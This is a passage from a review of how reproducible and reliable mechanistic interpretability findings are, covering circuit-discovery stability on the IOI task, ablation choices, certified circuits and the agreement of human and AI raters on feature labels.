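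McCracken and colleagues hold that the coset account refuted the matrix account as a universal explanation, and they do not cite the ρ-set paper. They conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they have not tested the groups between modular addition and permutations. Networks that add modulo 53 cannot use exact cosets, but by the conjecture's looser definition they probably use approximate ones. The comparison with those networks still shows that the interventions cannot confirm the original coset account, but it is not evidence against the looser version.

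### A proposal for continuous auditing

Lan and colleagues begin their case for auditing interpretability research with the permutation dispute. They point out that both conflicting papers had passed peer review and seemed credible, and that readers could not tell which to believe until a third paper appeared. They also write that the two accounts could not be compared because of their experimental methods. That seems wrong, since the coset team had deliberately reproduced the original architecture and task. The teams differed in what they looked for and in which observations they considered explained.

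The proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform where researchers can post work that papers rarely include, such as replications, failed replications, partial results and criticism, and others can comment on it or continue it at any time. To encourage this, the platform would keep a record of each person's reviews and contributions. The second is a set of guidelines that the community would draw up from these discussions and keep revising. Anyone could propose a rule, and others would argue for or against it with links to experiments.

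The third part is a system that records the experiments, assumptions and other claims that each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people who follow those claims. AI agents could trace the connections and rerun published code, with humans checking the results.

The proposal's example guidelines give mixed results when applied to the permutation papers. One is to back up correlations with ablations or other interventions, which both of the conflicting papers had done. Another is to check that a method fails where it should, such as on a random network. A reviewer who had insisted on this check for the coset interventions might have discovered before publication that they also "succeed" on addition modulo 53.

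The ρ-set account required new mathematics, so no guideline would have produced it. Existing channels also worked fairly well here. All three teams released their code, Chughtai discussed the project with the coset team, and the coset team thanked Nanda in their acknowledgements for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. Disputes between teams not in contact would be a better test of the platform, but Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited users or run a trial when they published the proposal.

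## One language-model circuit under thousands of analysis settings

The permutation networks were small enough for researchers to check an account against every possible input. Nobody can do that with a language model, so the circuits researchers find in one depend more heavily on the prompts, ablations and metrics they choose. The most studied circuit is the one GPT-2 small uses to continue a prompt like "After Mary and John arrived at the station, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

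In August 2026, Mahale published an analysis of this task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Among the combinations that produced a circuit, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements about how the model does the task. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, but some remains among circuits of the same size.

### The circuit reported in 2022

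Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The team proposed that it does so in three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
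3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The team looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced the information it sends directly to the output with what it would have sent for a prompt with three unrelated names. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect, so the team repeated the procedure to find the heads that influence those. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven groups named after their roles.

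To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names. In the original prompts, one name always occurs twice, and averages over those prompts would have passed that information to the circuit. The prompts with three unrelated names have the same grammar as the originals, so their averages still carry the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore only has to account for which name the model picks.

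Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests and that they had left the layers between the attention layers largely unexamined. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all but the first left the model unable to do the task. Some heads also copy the name to the output only when the researchers knock out the heads that normally do so. Which heads look important therefore depends on what the researchers have already removed.

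### Six choices in one test

Chughtai, who had led the first of the permutation studies, later examined how researchers test circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons or features)
- whether to ablate a whole component or a single connection
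- what to put in place of the original activation
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. This test leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the circuit.

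*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how much this matters for partial circuits in a different task, in which models copy a word from earlier in the text. The circuits' accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher when the researchers kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components than when they kept only the selected connections.

If a researcher replaces activations outside the circuit with zeros instead of averages, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name comes next. The same circuit in the same model could therefore pass one test and fail the other. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

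### Turning circuits into statements

Mahale used the software that Miller and colleagues had released and varied seven choices at once: seven search objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted text, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt wordings and five random seeds. Two of the ablation methods do not use corrupted text, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and text, and 18,480 specifications in total. A software error made every run with one of the search objectives crash, which left 15,840.

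The European Union's AI Act motivated the study. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation on, among other things, the system's general logic, and a provider might use a circuit as evidence. Mahale argues that such a filing is useful only if a second competent analyst, with the same system and tool, would file a compatible one.

To compare filings, Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns any circuit into a short statement. In its main version, the statement gives the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), which makes nine possible statements. Mahale did not let a language model write them, because its inconsistency would have added to the variation.

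A fixed program keeps the interpreter's wording out of the comparison, but its statements give only a circuit's location and size, not what it computes. They could not describe the three steps that Wang and colleagues proposed. Two circuits that carry out the same three steps in different layers would count as a disagreement.

Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. In 8,279 specifications (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a statement.

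### How often the statements disagree

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N specifications produce statements and n*ₖ* of them produce statement *k*, it is

F = 1 − Σ n*ₖ*(n*ₖ* − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten specifications produce one statement five times, another three times and a third twice. Then F = 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) / 90, or 0.69. If nine possible statements were spread evenly over many specifications, F would be about 0.89.

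In Mahale's grid it was 0.732. The most common statement, reached under 41.1% of specifications, was that a distributed circuit dominated by early layers produced the behaviour. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit dominated by late layers produced it. Half of all pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 4% or less, and only 1% had an overlap above 80%.

The table shows how much disagreement remains when both specifications in a pair share one of the choices.

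| Choice | Options in the grid | Flip rate when both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Method of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted text | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on a metric reduces disagreement the most, but well over half of the pairs still disagree. Fixing only the ablation method or only the corrupted text has much less effect on the statements, even though these two choices together explain most of the variation in circuit size.

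### The effect of circuit size

Mahale's headline figures compare circuits of very different sizes. The whole model has roughly 32,500 connections. About a third of the circuits have only ten of them, and 27% have 10,000. Even if a ten-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.1%. Pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of all pairs, so part of the low overlap is due to the difference in size.

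The same applies to the contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections received the early-layer, distributed statement, and they make up 87% of the circuits that received it. The circuits that received the sparse, late-layer statement are much smaller. If two analysts reported these two statements, one would often be describing a large share of the network and the other a handful of connections, and both might be right about their own circuit.

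Circuit size also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the interpreter wants to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a model trained in the standard way, 512 connections were enough for 70% faithfulness on IOI, but 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000.

Mahale reran the comparison after dropping circuit size from the statement, leaving only the dominant layers, and the flip rate fell to 57.3%. When Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size, it fell to 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%), still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance.

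The 27.1% is not very reassuring, because nearly nine in ten of the equal-sized pairs consist of two circuits with ten connections or two with 10,000. When the statements include circuit size, 45% of the ten-connection pairs lead to different statements, and none of the 10,000-connection pairs do. The sizes in between are more informative because the published IOI circuit has 963 connections, by the count of Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Among Mahale's 380 circuits with 1,000 connections, which is close to that size, 51% of pairs led to different statements.

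Mahale also compared the results with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones, so the searches do pick up something about the model that survives a change of settings. Over all sizes, the random circuits had the lower flip rate, 67.7% against 73.2%. This overall comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and intermediate layers in the model, so all such circuits receive the same statement.

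### Settings in place of analysts

The 73.2% in Mahale's study is not an estimate of how often two researchers would disagree. No people took part, and the grid gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real researchers tend to use the same defaults and would probably try again if a search returned a circuit that could not do the task. Both habits would make their results more alike. But researchers also choose their own prompts and tools, including methods this software does not offer, and describe circuits in their own words, which could make their results differ more.

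The grid does show how much room the tools leave for different conclusions. An interpreter could find published settings to support the expectation that the early layers do the main computation, or that the late layers do. In the earlier experiment on AI analysts with assigned opinions, that kind of freedom was enough to make their conclusions diverge.

The four metrics lost unequal numbers of specifications to discarding, which is another reason for caution. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the researcher removes the circuit, kept 3,947 of its 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does by itself, kept only 877, so more than half of the statements come from comprehensiveness. Removing ten important connections can ruin the output even if those ten could never produce it alone, which may be why the grid contains so many tiny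 circuits.

Mahale tested only one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m, a model of a different design, had been preregistered but not yet run when the paper appeared.

### Whether different circuits compute the same thing

If a model contains several circuits that do the same job, two interpreters could find different ones and both be right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

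There are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. To find out which steps a network uses, researchers look for neurons that represent an intermediate step, change their values, and check whether the output changes as it would under that algorithm.

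Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on every group of neurons, and each passed this test perfectly in several places in the network. They also found many subnetworks that computed the function without error, and several consistent interpretations of a single subnetwork. They conclude that the field's usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation.

They leave open whether this is a problem. Any explanation that passes the tests may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but knowing what the model actually does requires stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that agree. Regulatory filings seem to require that knowledge, since an auditor who receives two incompatible accounts of a system cannot tell which one to rely on.

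*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the question in real language models. The researchers had five Pythia models copy words from earlier in a sequence, using rare words in some runs and common words in others, and extracted 75 circuits. The average overlap between circuits for different groups of words was 0.37 in the largest model and 0.76 in the smallest, which could suggest that the models handle rare and common words differently.

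Several tests pointed the other way. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches on the same group of words, yet each circuit worked about as well on the test prompts from another search as on its own. The paper attributes this to redundancy. If a model has several routes for the same information, a search that removes connections one at a time has to keep one of them, and small differences in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

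The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on the first word of the prompt, and confirmed by ablation that the networks used different components for each rule. In these networks, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the study and responds by comparing which prompts the two circuits in each pair answered correctly. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, meaning they agreed hardly more often than two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

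This reply doesn't settle the matter, because kappa can be near zero for reasons unrelated to differences in mechanism. Mahale's least accurate circuits answered only 51% of prompts correctly, about what guessing between the two names would achieve. Two circuits that are guessing will not agree beyond chance, whatever their mechanisms. The most accurate circuits answered 95% correctly. Two such circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance, so kappa depends almost entirely on whether they fail on the same few prompts.

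An appendix to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides a direct comparison, using circuits that had passed the transfer tests. For all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same group of words and only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different groups. A kappa near zero therefore cannot distinguish Mahale's circuits from ones that the other team considers interchangeable. The low kappa does show that the circuits in both studies make different mistakes, so "interchangeable" refers to overall accuracy.

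The objection has limits, though. The copying study used one main search method and varied only the words in the prompts, and nearly all its circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's searches used faster methods that estimate the effect of many patches at once. In the copying study, circuits from one of these methods (EAP-IG) recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while equally large circuits from the main method recovered 79% to 99%. Circuits that recover so little accuracy cannot do the task, so they are not alternative explanations of how the model does it.

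Running the transfer tests on Mahale's circuits that perform the task would help. If their distinctive connections turned out to be interchangeable, the remaining disagreement between statements would be mostly about which of several equivalent routes the search happened to keep.

### Whether scores pick the better circuit

Researchers with several candidate circuits usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues tested whether this picks the circuit that best reproduces the model's answers. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scored both on one set of prompts by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's, and then counted how often each gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. (For one task, comparing years, they counted correct completions instead.)

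On four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Both the score and the final test replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. When the score used average activations instead, as Wang and colleagues had, the worse circuit got the better score in 18.8% to 46.2% of pairs.

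Many of these errors are small. When the score used activations from other prompts, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by only one or two percentage points on average, in a final test of 100 prompts. Some reversals are also expected because a score based on probabilities and a count of matching answers measure different things. A separate experiment compared edited versions of the published IOI circuit. Scores based on averages ranked the worse of two versions higher in 24.7% of pairs, and that version was worse by an average of 6.3 points. Scores based on zeros did so in 19.5% of pairs, with an average gap of 15 points.

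Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced activations disturb the parts of the circuit that receive them, and that this affects some circuits more than others. They selected 100 pairs in which the score was wrong on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the model's original activations outside the circuits. In 96 pairs they found a restoration that corrected the ranking. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, so some successes on the first set of prompts could have been luck, but they counted only those that also worked on the second set.

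The final test in these comparisons also replaced activations outside the circuit, so the "better" circuit is better only under one kind of ablation. In that test, the circuit Wang and colleagues published gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time. Four automated methods found circuits of the same size, which averaged between 86% and 98%.

### Requiring and improving stability

Mahale proposes a test of whether a statement is stable enough to file with a regulator. The provider would list all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then run the whole grid and report how often the commonest statement occurs. The statement is "filable" if

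share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerance. The loosest tolerance that Mahale considers is 20%, which requires a share of 80%. The IOI statements reached 41.1%. Even the vaguest version, a choice between two statements intended for people affected by a decision, reached only 72.9%.

The test is practical because the regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. But a false statement could pass if enough settings produced it. Mahale's random circuits with 1,000 or more connections would pass with a share of 100%, because they all receive the same statement. A provider could also pass by listing few settings or by writing a program that produces only vague statements. Requiring a comparison with random circuits of the same size would expose the vague statements, but someone other than the provider would still have to check the list of settings.

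Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make a less demanding proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommending that researchers treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and report how stable it is. They tested EAP-IG on three tasks and three models. When they resampled the same prompts with replacement, so that some appeared repeatedly and others not at all, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 when they generated new prompts the same way as the originals and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Paraphrasing therefore changed the circuits much less than resampling did, although *Certified Circuits* cites this study for marked changes under paraphrasing.

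The choice of settings could affect the circuit more than the choice of prompts. For IOI in one Llama model, seven configurations from this family of methods produced circuits whose overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. As with Mahale's smallest circuits, their instability is better evidence of weak circuits than of competing explanations.

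*Certified Circuits* offers a way to make the circuits themselves more stable. The method works with any search program:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability *p*, and search for a circuit in what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, after allowing for sampling error.

With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include a component then stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples, where *r* is log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down. If *p* is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Raising *p* to 0.99 increases *r* to 59, but each search uses only about 1% of the data, so the dataset must be large.

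On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary EAP-IG circuit but matched its 100% accuracy, and it did slightly better on prompts of a different kind. This suggests that many of the unstable connections it left out were unnecessary.

The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, and these caused little of the disagreement in Mahale's grid. Using the same random seed, and so the same sample of prompts, lowered the flip rate only from 73.2% to 73.1%, whereas using the same metric lowered it to 59.4%. An interpreter could take a similar vote across metrics and ablation methods and keep only the connections that most of them select, but the guarantee would not cover those choices.

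## Human raters judging and labelling features

Mahale's fixed program kept human wording out of the comparison between circuits. Features have no such program, so somebody has to read the texts that activate a feature and decide what they have in common. Researchers ask raters to judge whether a feature makes sense, judge whether an existing label fits it, or write a label from scratch.

Raters can agree on one of these tasks and disagree on another. Two raters can both be sure that a feature makes sense while one thinks it stands for plural nouns and the other thinks it stands for words ending in -s. Both might also accept the label "plural nouns" if they were shown it, although only one would have written it. In recent work, experienced raters agreed well on whether features make sense and on whether a given explanation is plausible. Raters wrote labels in several of the studies covered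 here, but none of the studies measured how much people agree when they write labels unaided.

### Whether a feature makes sense

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic asked one member of their own team to score 162 SAE features and single neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, the rater looked at texts that activated it at levels from barely active to the maximum, and at the words it made more likely to come next. The rater then formed an interpretation and scored it out of 14 for confidence, fit with the texts and predicted words, and specificity. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. Another rater would probably also have found a large gap, but the study could not measure agreement between raters because it had only one.

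Two 2024 studies from Google DeepMind used more raters and a simpler question. Raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature was interpretable, and added a short explanation where they could. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared a new type of SAE with the standard type in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model and seven judged 192 from another. All the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of SAE features. They did not know which SAE a feature came from, except that they could tell which features belonged to the second model's attention layers.

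Each feature had only one rater, so this study could not measure agreement either. To keep differences in strictness from biasing the comparison, it gave every rater matched features from both types of SAE, so a lenient rater would raise both averages. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new type scored 0.13 higher on average (90% interval 0 to 0.26). The overall share of features that count as interpretable still depends on how strict these raters were.

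In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) followed much the same procedure with 81 SAEs of three types. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, in random order and without knowing which SAE it came from, for a total of 405 ratings. The three types received similar ratings. The paper reports no figure for agreement between raters, and neither DeepMind study compares the explanations the raters wrote.

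In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced the rater's opinion with a test that has a right answer. The rater sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. The activating words are highlighted in the four texts, and random words are highlighted in the fifth so that it doesn't stand out for having no highlighting. A rater who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

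The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. On a set of 40 features that two people tested, their scores correlated at 0.87. The scores of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so how closely the model appears to match human judgement depends on which person it is compared with.

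The 0.87 correlation comes from only three to five questions per feature, so a person's score for a feature could take only four to six values. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. If one rater scored 90%, 70% and 50% on three features and another scored 60%, 40% and 20%, the correlation would be perfect, although the features made much more sense to the first rater. Paulo and Belrose found that people scored higher than Claude on most features.

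The test also doesn't measure what the raters think a feature means. Two people could pick out the same odd text for different reasons and still count as agreeing.

### Whether an explanation fits

The highest agreement on an explanation comes from *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026), in which an AI agent described what activates a feature, which words the feature then promotes, and how the two are connected. In the paper's running example, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers with experience of SAEs independently rated 40 of these explanations without seeing the automated scores. They scored how plausible the connection was on a five-point scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.841, and their scores were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features.

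The choice of features probably raised that kappa. The researchers included features with low, middle and high automated scores, and kappa tends to be higher when the items differ widely. In the main experiment, 80% of the 250 features passed every automated criterion, so a random sample would have contained fewer clear failures. The two researchers also rated how well the description of the activating texts fitted, which is closer to judging an ordinary feature label. However, the paper reports their agreement only on the connection.

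The same two people agreed less when they had to classify the connection as "equivalent" (the feature promotes the same concept that activates it), a "shift" (it promotes a different but related concept) or a "break" (there is no coherent relation). They agreed on 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply chance agreement of 29%. Raters who used three categories in the same proportions would agree by chance at least 33% of the time, so these two must have used the categories in different proportions.

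One of the paper's main findings depends on this classification. A language model sorted the features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, and classified 70.7% of them as shifts or breaks. The paper does not categorize the two researchers' 12 disagreements. If most were about what counts as equivalent, another interpreter could arrive at a noticeably different percentage, but if most were about whether a feature was a shift or a break, the percentage would hardly change.

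### Detection and fuzzing scores

Asking whether a label seems plausible is slow and invites raters to be generous, so researchers often calculate a detection score instead. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, did so as follows:

1. Collect 15 texts that activate the feature and mark the activating words.
2. Have a language model read them and write a label of at most 30 words.
3. Give a judge, in this case a second language model, the label and 15 new texts, without any activations, and ask which of the new texts activate the feature.
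4. Compare the answers with the feature's real activations. The share of correct answers is the score.

One label in the paper describes a feature that responds to words for round or circular shapes. Five of the 15 test texts describe something round, such as a Dalek with "two big round holes". Another mentions the eleventh round of a competition, and the judge has to decide whether the label covers that use of "round".

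A fuzzing score tests whether the label also picks out the right words:

1. Take texts and highlight words in them, sometimes the ones that activate the feature and sometimes others.
2. Give a judge the label and the highlighted texts, and ask in each case whether the highlighted word activates the feature.
3. Count the share of correct answers.

Suppose a feature responds to words for round shapes, but most of the texts that activate it are about the Moon. The label "astronomy" could score well on detection because it selects roughly the right texts. The label would score badly on fuzzing because it gives a judge no reason to choose "circular" over "Moon" in "a circular crater on the Moon".

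Jin and colleagues recruited three people at a university to check their AI judge, GPT-5-mini. For each of 30 features, the annotators read the activating texts, wrote their own label and made 15 predictions. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. If about a third of the test texts activate a feature, as in the round-shapes example, chance agreement would be 56% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.94.

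The three annotators disagreed with GPT-5-mini on only about 10, 15 and 11 of their 450 predictions, but the correlation between human and AI scores for individual features averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. The correlation can be this low despite the close agreement because each score rests on 15 predictions, so one different answer changes it by almost seven percentage points. The average detection score for these types of SAE was about 92%, which leaves little room for features to differ, so a few disagreements were enough to change which features scored higher. Detection scores are therefore more trustworthy when averaged over many features than when used to choose between two labels.

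The comparison also changes more than the judge, because the annotators had seen the activating texts and used their own labels, while GPT-5-mini had only a label written by a language model. The 97.3% figure shows that these differences rarely affected the answers, either because the labels were similar or because the test texts were easy. Comparing the annotators' labels with one another would have helped to show which explanation is right and measured how well people agree when they label features unaided, but the paper reports no such comparison.

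Detection tests are often easy because they combine texts that activate the feature with random texts. They seldom include a text that fits the label but leaves the feature inactive. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts by having a language model imitate the ones that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the imitations and 23 on no more than a fifth.

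In a blinded check, human raters compared 62 imitations that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it. They judged 79% of the imitations "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Raters who worked from the activating texts could therefore agree on a sensible label for such a feature and still be wrong about when it is active.

### Crowd ratings of vision networks

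Expert raters are scarce, so researchers studying vision networks often pay crowd workers to judge labels for individual neurons. They usually show workers the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label matches. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method ignores both weaker activations and images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

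The researchers give the workers a simpler job. Each worker sees a label, such as "lizard", and 15 images, and selects the images that match the label. The researchers then calculate the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations. The workers never see the activations, so they cannot read a pattern into them.

Human raters make mistakes even when a neuron has a clear label. In a trial with five such neurons, nine workers judged each of 300 images, and 13% of their answers contradicted the dataset's labels. If those errors were independent, two workers would agree on about 77% of images. When a concept is rare, errors at this rate can produce more false positives than correct detections. Among 1,000 images that include a single lizard, a worker with a 13% error rate would wrongly report a lizard in about 130 of them.

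The team reduced the damage in two ways. They showed workers more of the images in which the neuron was strongly active and an image model called SigLIP detected the concept, then gave each of those answers less weight to correct for the uneven selection. They also combined the answers using Bayes' rule:

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × (0.87 / 0.13)^(number of yes answers − number of no answers)

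Each yes multiplies the odds by about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same amount. If the prior probability is 1%, two yes answers raise it to only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate sets the prior at 50%, the same two answers raise it to 98%. The result then depends on SigLIP's estimate as well as the workers' answers.

The main study compared five automated methods of labelling neurons in two networks, with two workers per image and 90 images per label. The highest-scoring method uses SigLIP to find labels, and SigLIP also provided the prior. The method still came first with a fixed prior of 1%, so SigLIP's influence on the prior does not explain the whole result. But its lead over the next-best method was larger with the SigLIP prior, rising from 0.021 to 0.029 in one network and from 0.028 to 0.052 in the other.

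In the CVPR 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that their approach needs about 13 times fewer images and three times fewer ratings per image, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 40. In the 2025 version, they also warn that crowd workers may favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge. Workers could check "dog" reliably but might struggle with "Norwich terrier", so the more precise label could score lower even if it described the neuron better.

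### What people write when they label features

None of these studies compared independently written labels, but a published collection of expert labels gives some idea of how people word them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that experts in an earlier project had written for 722 SAE features from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels between them. The most common, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared their label with at least one other, which McCann calls descriptive collision.

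McCann also calculated how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

The experts often knew more than they put in their labels. The labels averaged three words, but 70 features also had a note, and more than half of the notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Only the notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages.

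The 82.1% is probably higher than it would be for a random selection of features. Many of the labels concern singular and plural nouns, subjects and verbs, and McCann acknowledges that one model's features are concentrated in one conceptual area. Many of the shared labels also appear in more than one layer. A network can pass the same information through several layers, so the same label may be correct for those features, and a researcher who knows the layer can tell them apart. Sharing is a bigger problem within one layer, as with ten features all labelled "she". Of the 106 shared labels, 46 appear in only one layer.

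McCann expects AI systems to reuse labels even more than people do, but did not test this. AI systems could instead reuse labels less, since Jin and colleagues allowed theirs up to 30 words per label, ten times the average length of the human labels.

### One label for two features

Raters can all agree on a label that fails to identify the feature. For example, they might all give the label "round shapes" to two different features, one that responds to round shapes in descriptions of landscapes and another that responds to them in descriptions of products.

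| Text | Activates A | Activates B | Fits the label "round shapes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a circular crater on the Moon | yes | no | yes |
| the round basin left by a meteorite | yes | no | yes |
| a round oak dining table | no | yes | yes |
| a circular silver pendant | no | yes | yes |
| the train was late again | no | no | no |
| she teaches history | no | no | no |

Two raters who look at the texts for feature A might both label it "round shapes", especially if their instructions warn them against being too specific. They might give feature B the same label. The raters would agree perfectly, but nobody could use their labels to tell the two features apart.

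A detection test for A would use texts that activate A, such as the first two in the table, and texts chosen at random, such as the last two. The judge would get all four right. The test for B would use the middle two and the last two, and the judge would get those right as well. Fuzzing would not help, because "circular" and "round" are the right words to highlight for both features.

The detection test would expose the problem only if the texts for A happened to include the table or the pendant. If one random text in 200 describes something round, a test with ten random texts has about a 5% chance of including one. The chance is much higher for common concepts. Many random passages contain a plural noun, so if a feature responds to plural nouns only in algebra, a judge using the label "plural nouns" will get some answers wrong, which will lower the score.

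McCann's formal argument does not cover this difference. It proves that two features with the same label get the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test texts, but then an interpreter cannot use those texts to tell the features apart. Collision matters most when features overlap without being identical, and the result then depends on which texts the test includes.

To fix this, McCann proposes a discrimination score, which involves choosing those texts deliberately. For each feature, the method finds others that are active on many of the same texts. The judge then decides whether the label better fits a text that activates only that feature or one that activates only its neighbour. If the label were "round shapes", the judge would have to guess between the crater and the pendant and would score about 0.5. If it were "round features of a landscape", the judge would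 choose the crater and score 1. The method needs about 32 times as many judgements per feature as an ordinary detection test, and McCann has not yet tried it on real features.

An alternative that takes less work is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for one of the 101 "plural nouns" features would fall to 0.009. This is a poor substitute, because an interpreter could avoid the penalty by adding a different meaningless word to each label. It would also lower the scores of two features in different layers that share a label, even if the label correctly describes both.

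## Human experts and AI systems explaining the same components

Several studies have compared how people and AI systems explain the same features or attention heads. The AI systems often matched or beat the experts on the usual scores. Those scores are hard to trust because the tests for feature labels seem to favour short labels over carefully qualified ones, and the tests for circuits relied on published answers that the AI systems partly knew already. In one test of how to group attention heads, which did not use the published answers, the experts did at least as well as the AI systems did on average.

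### Experts and lay people predicting activations

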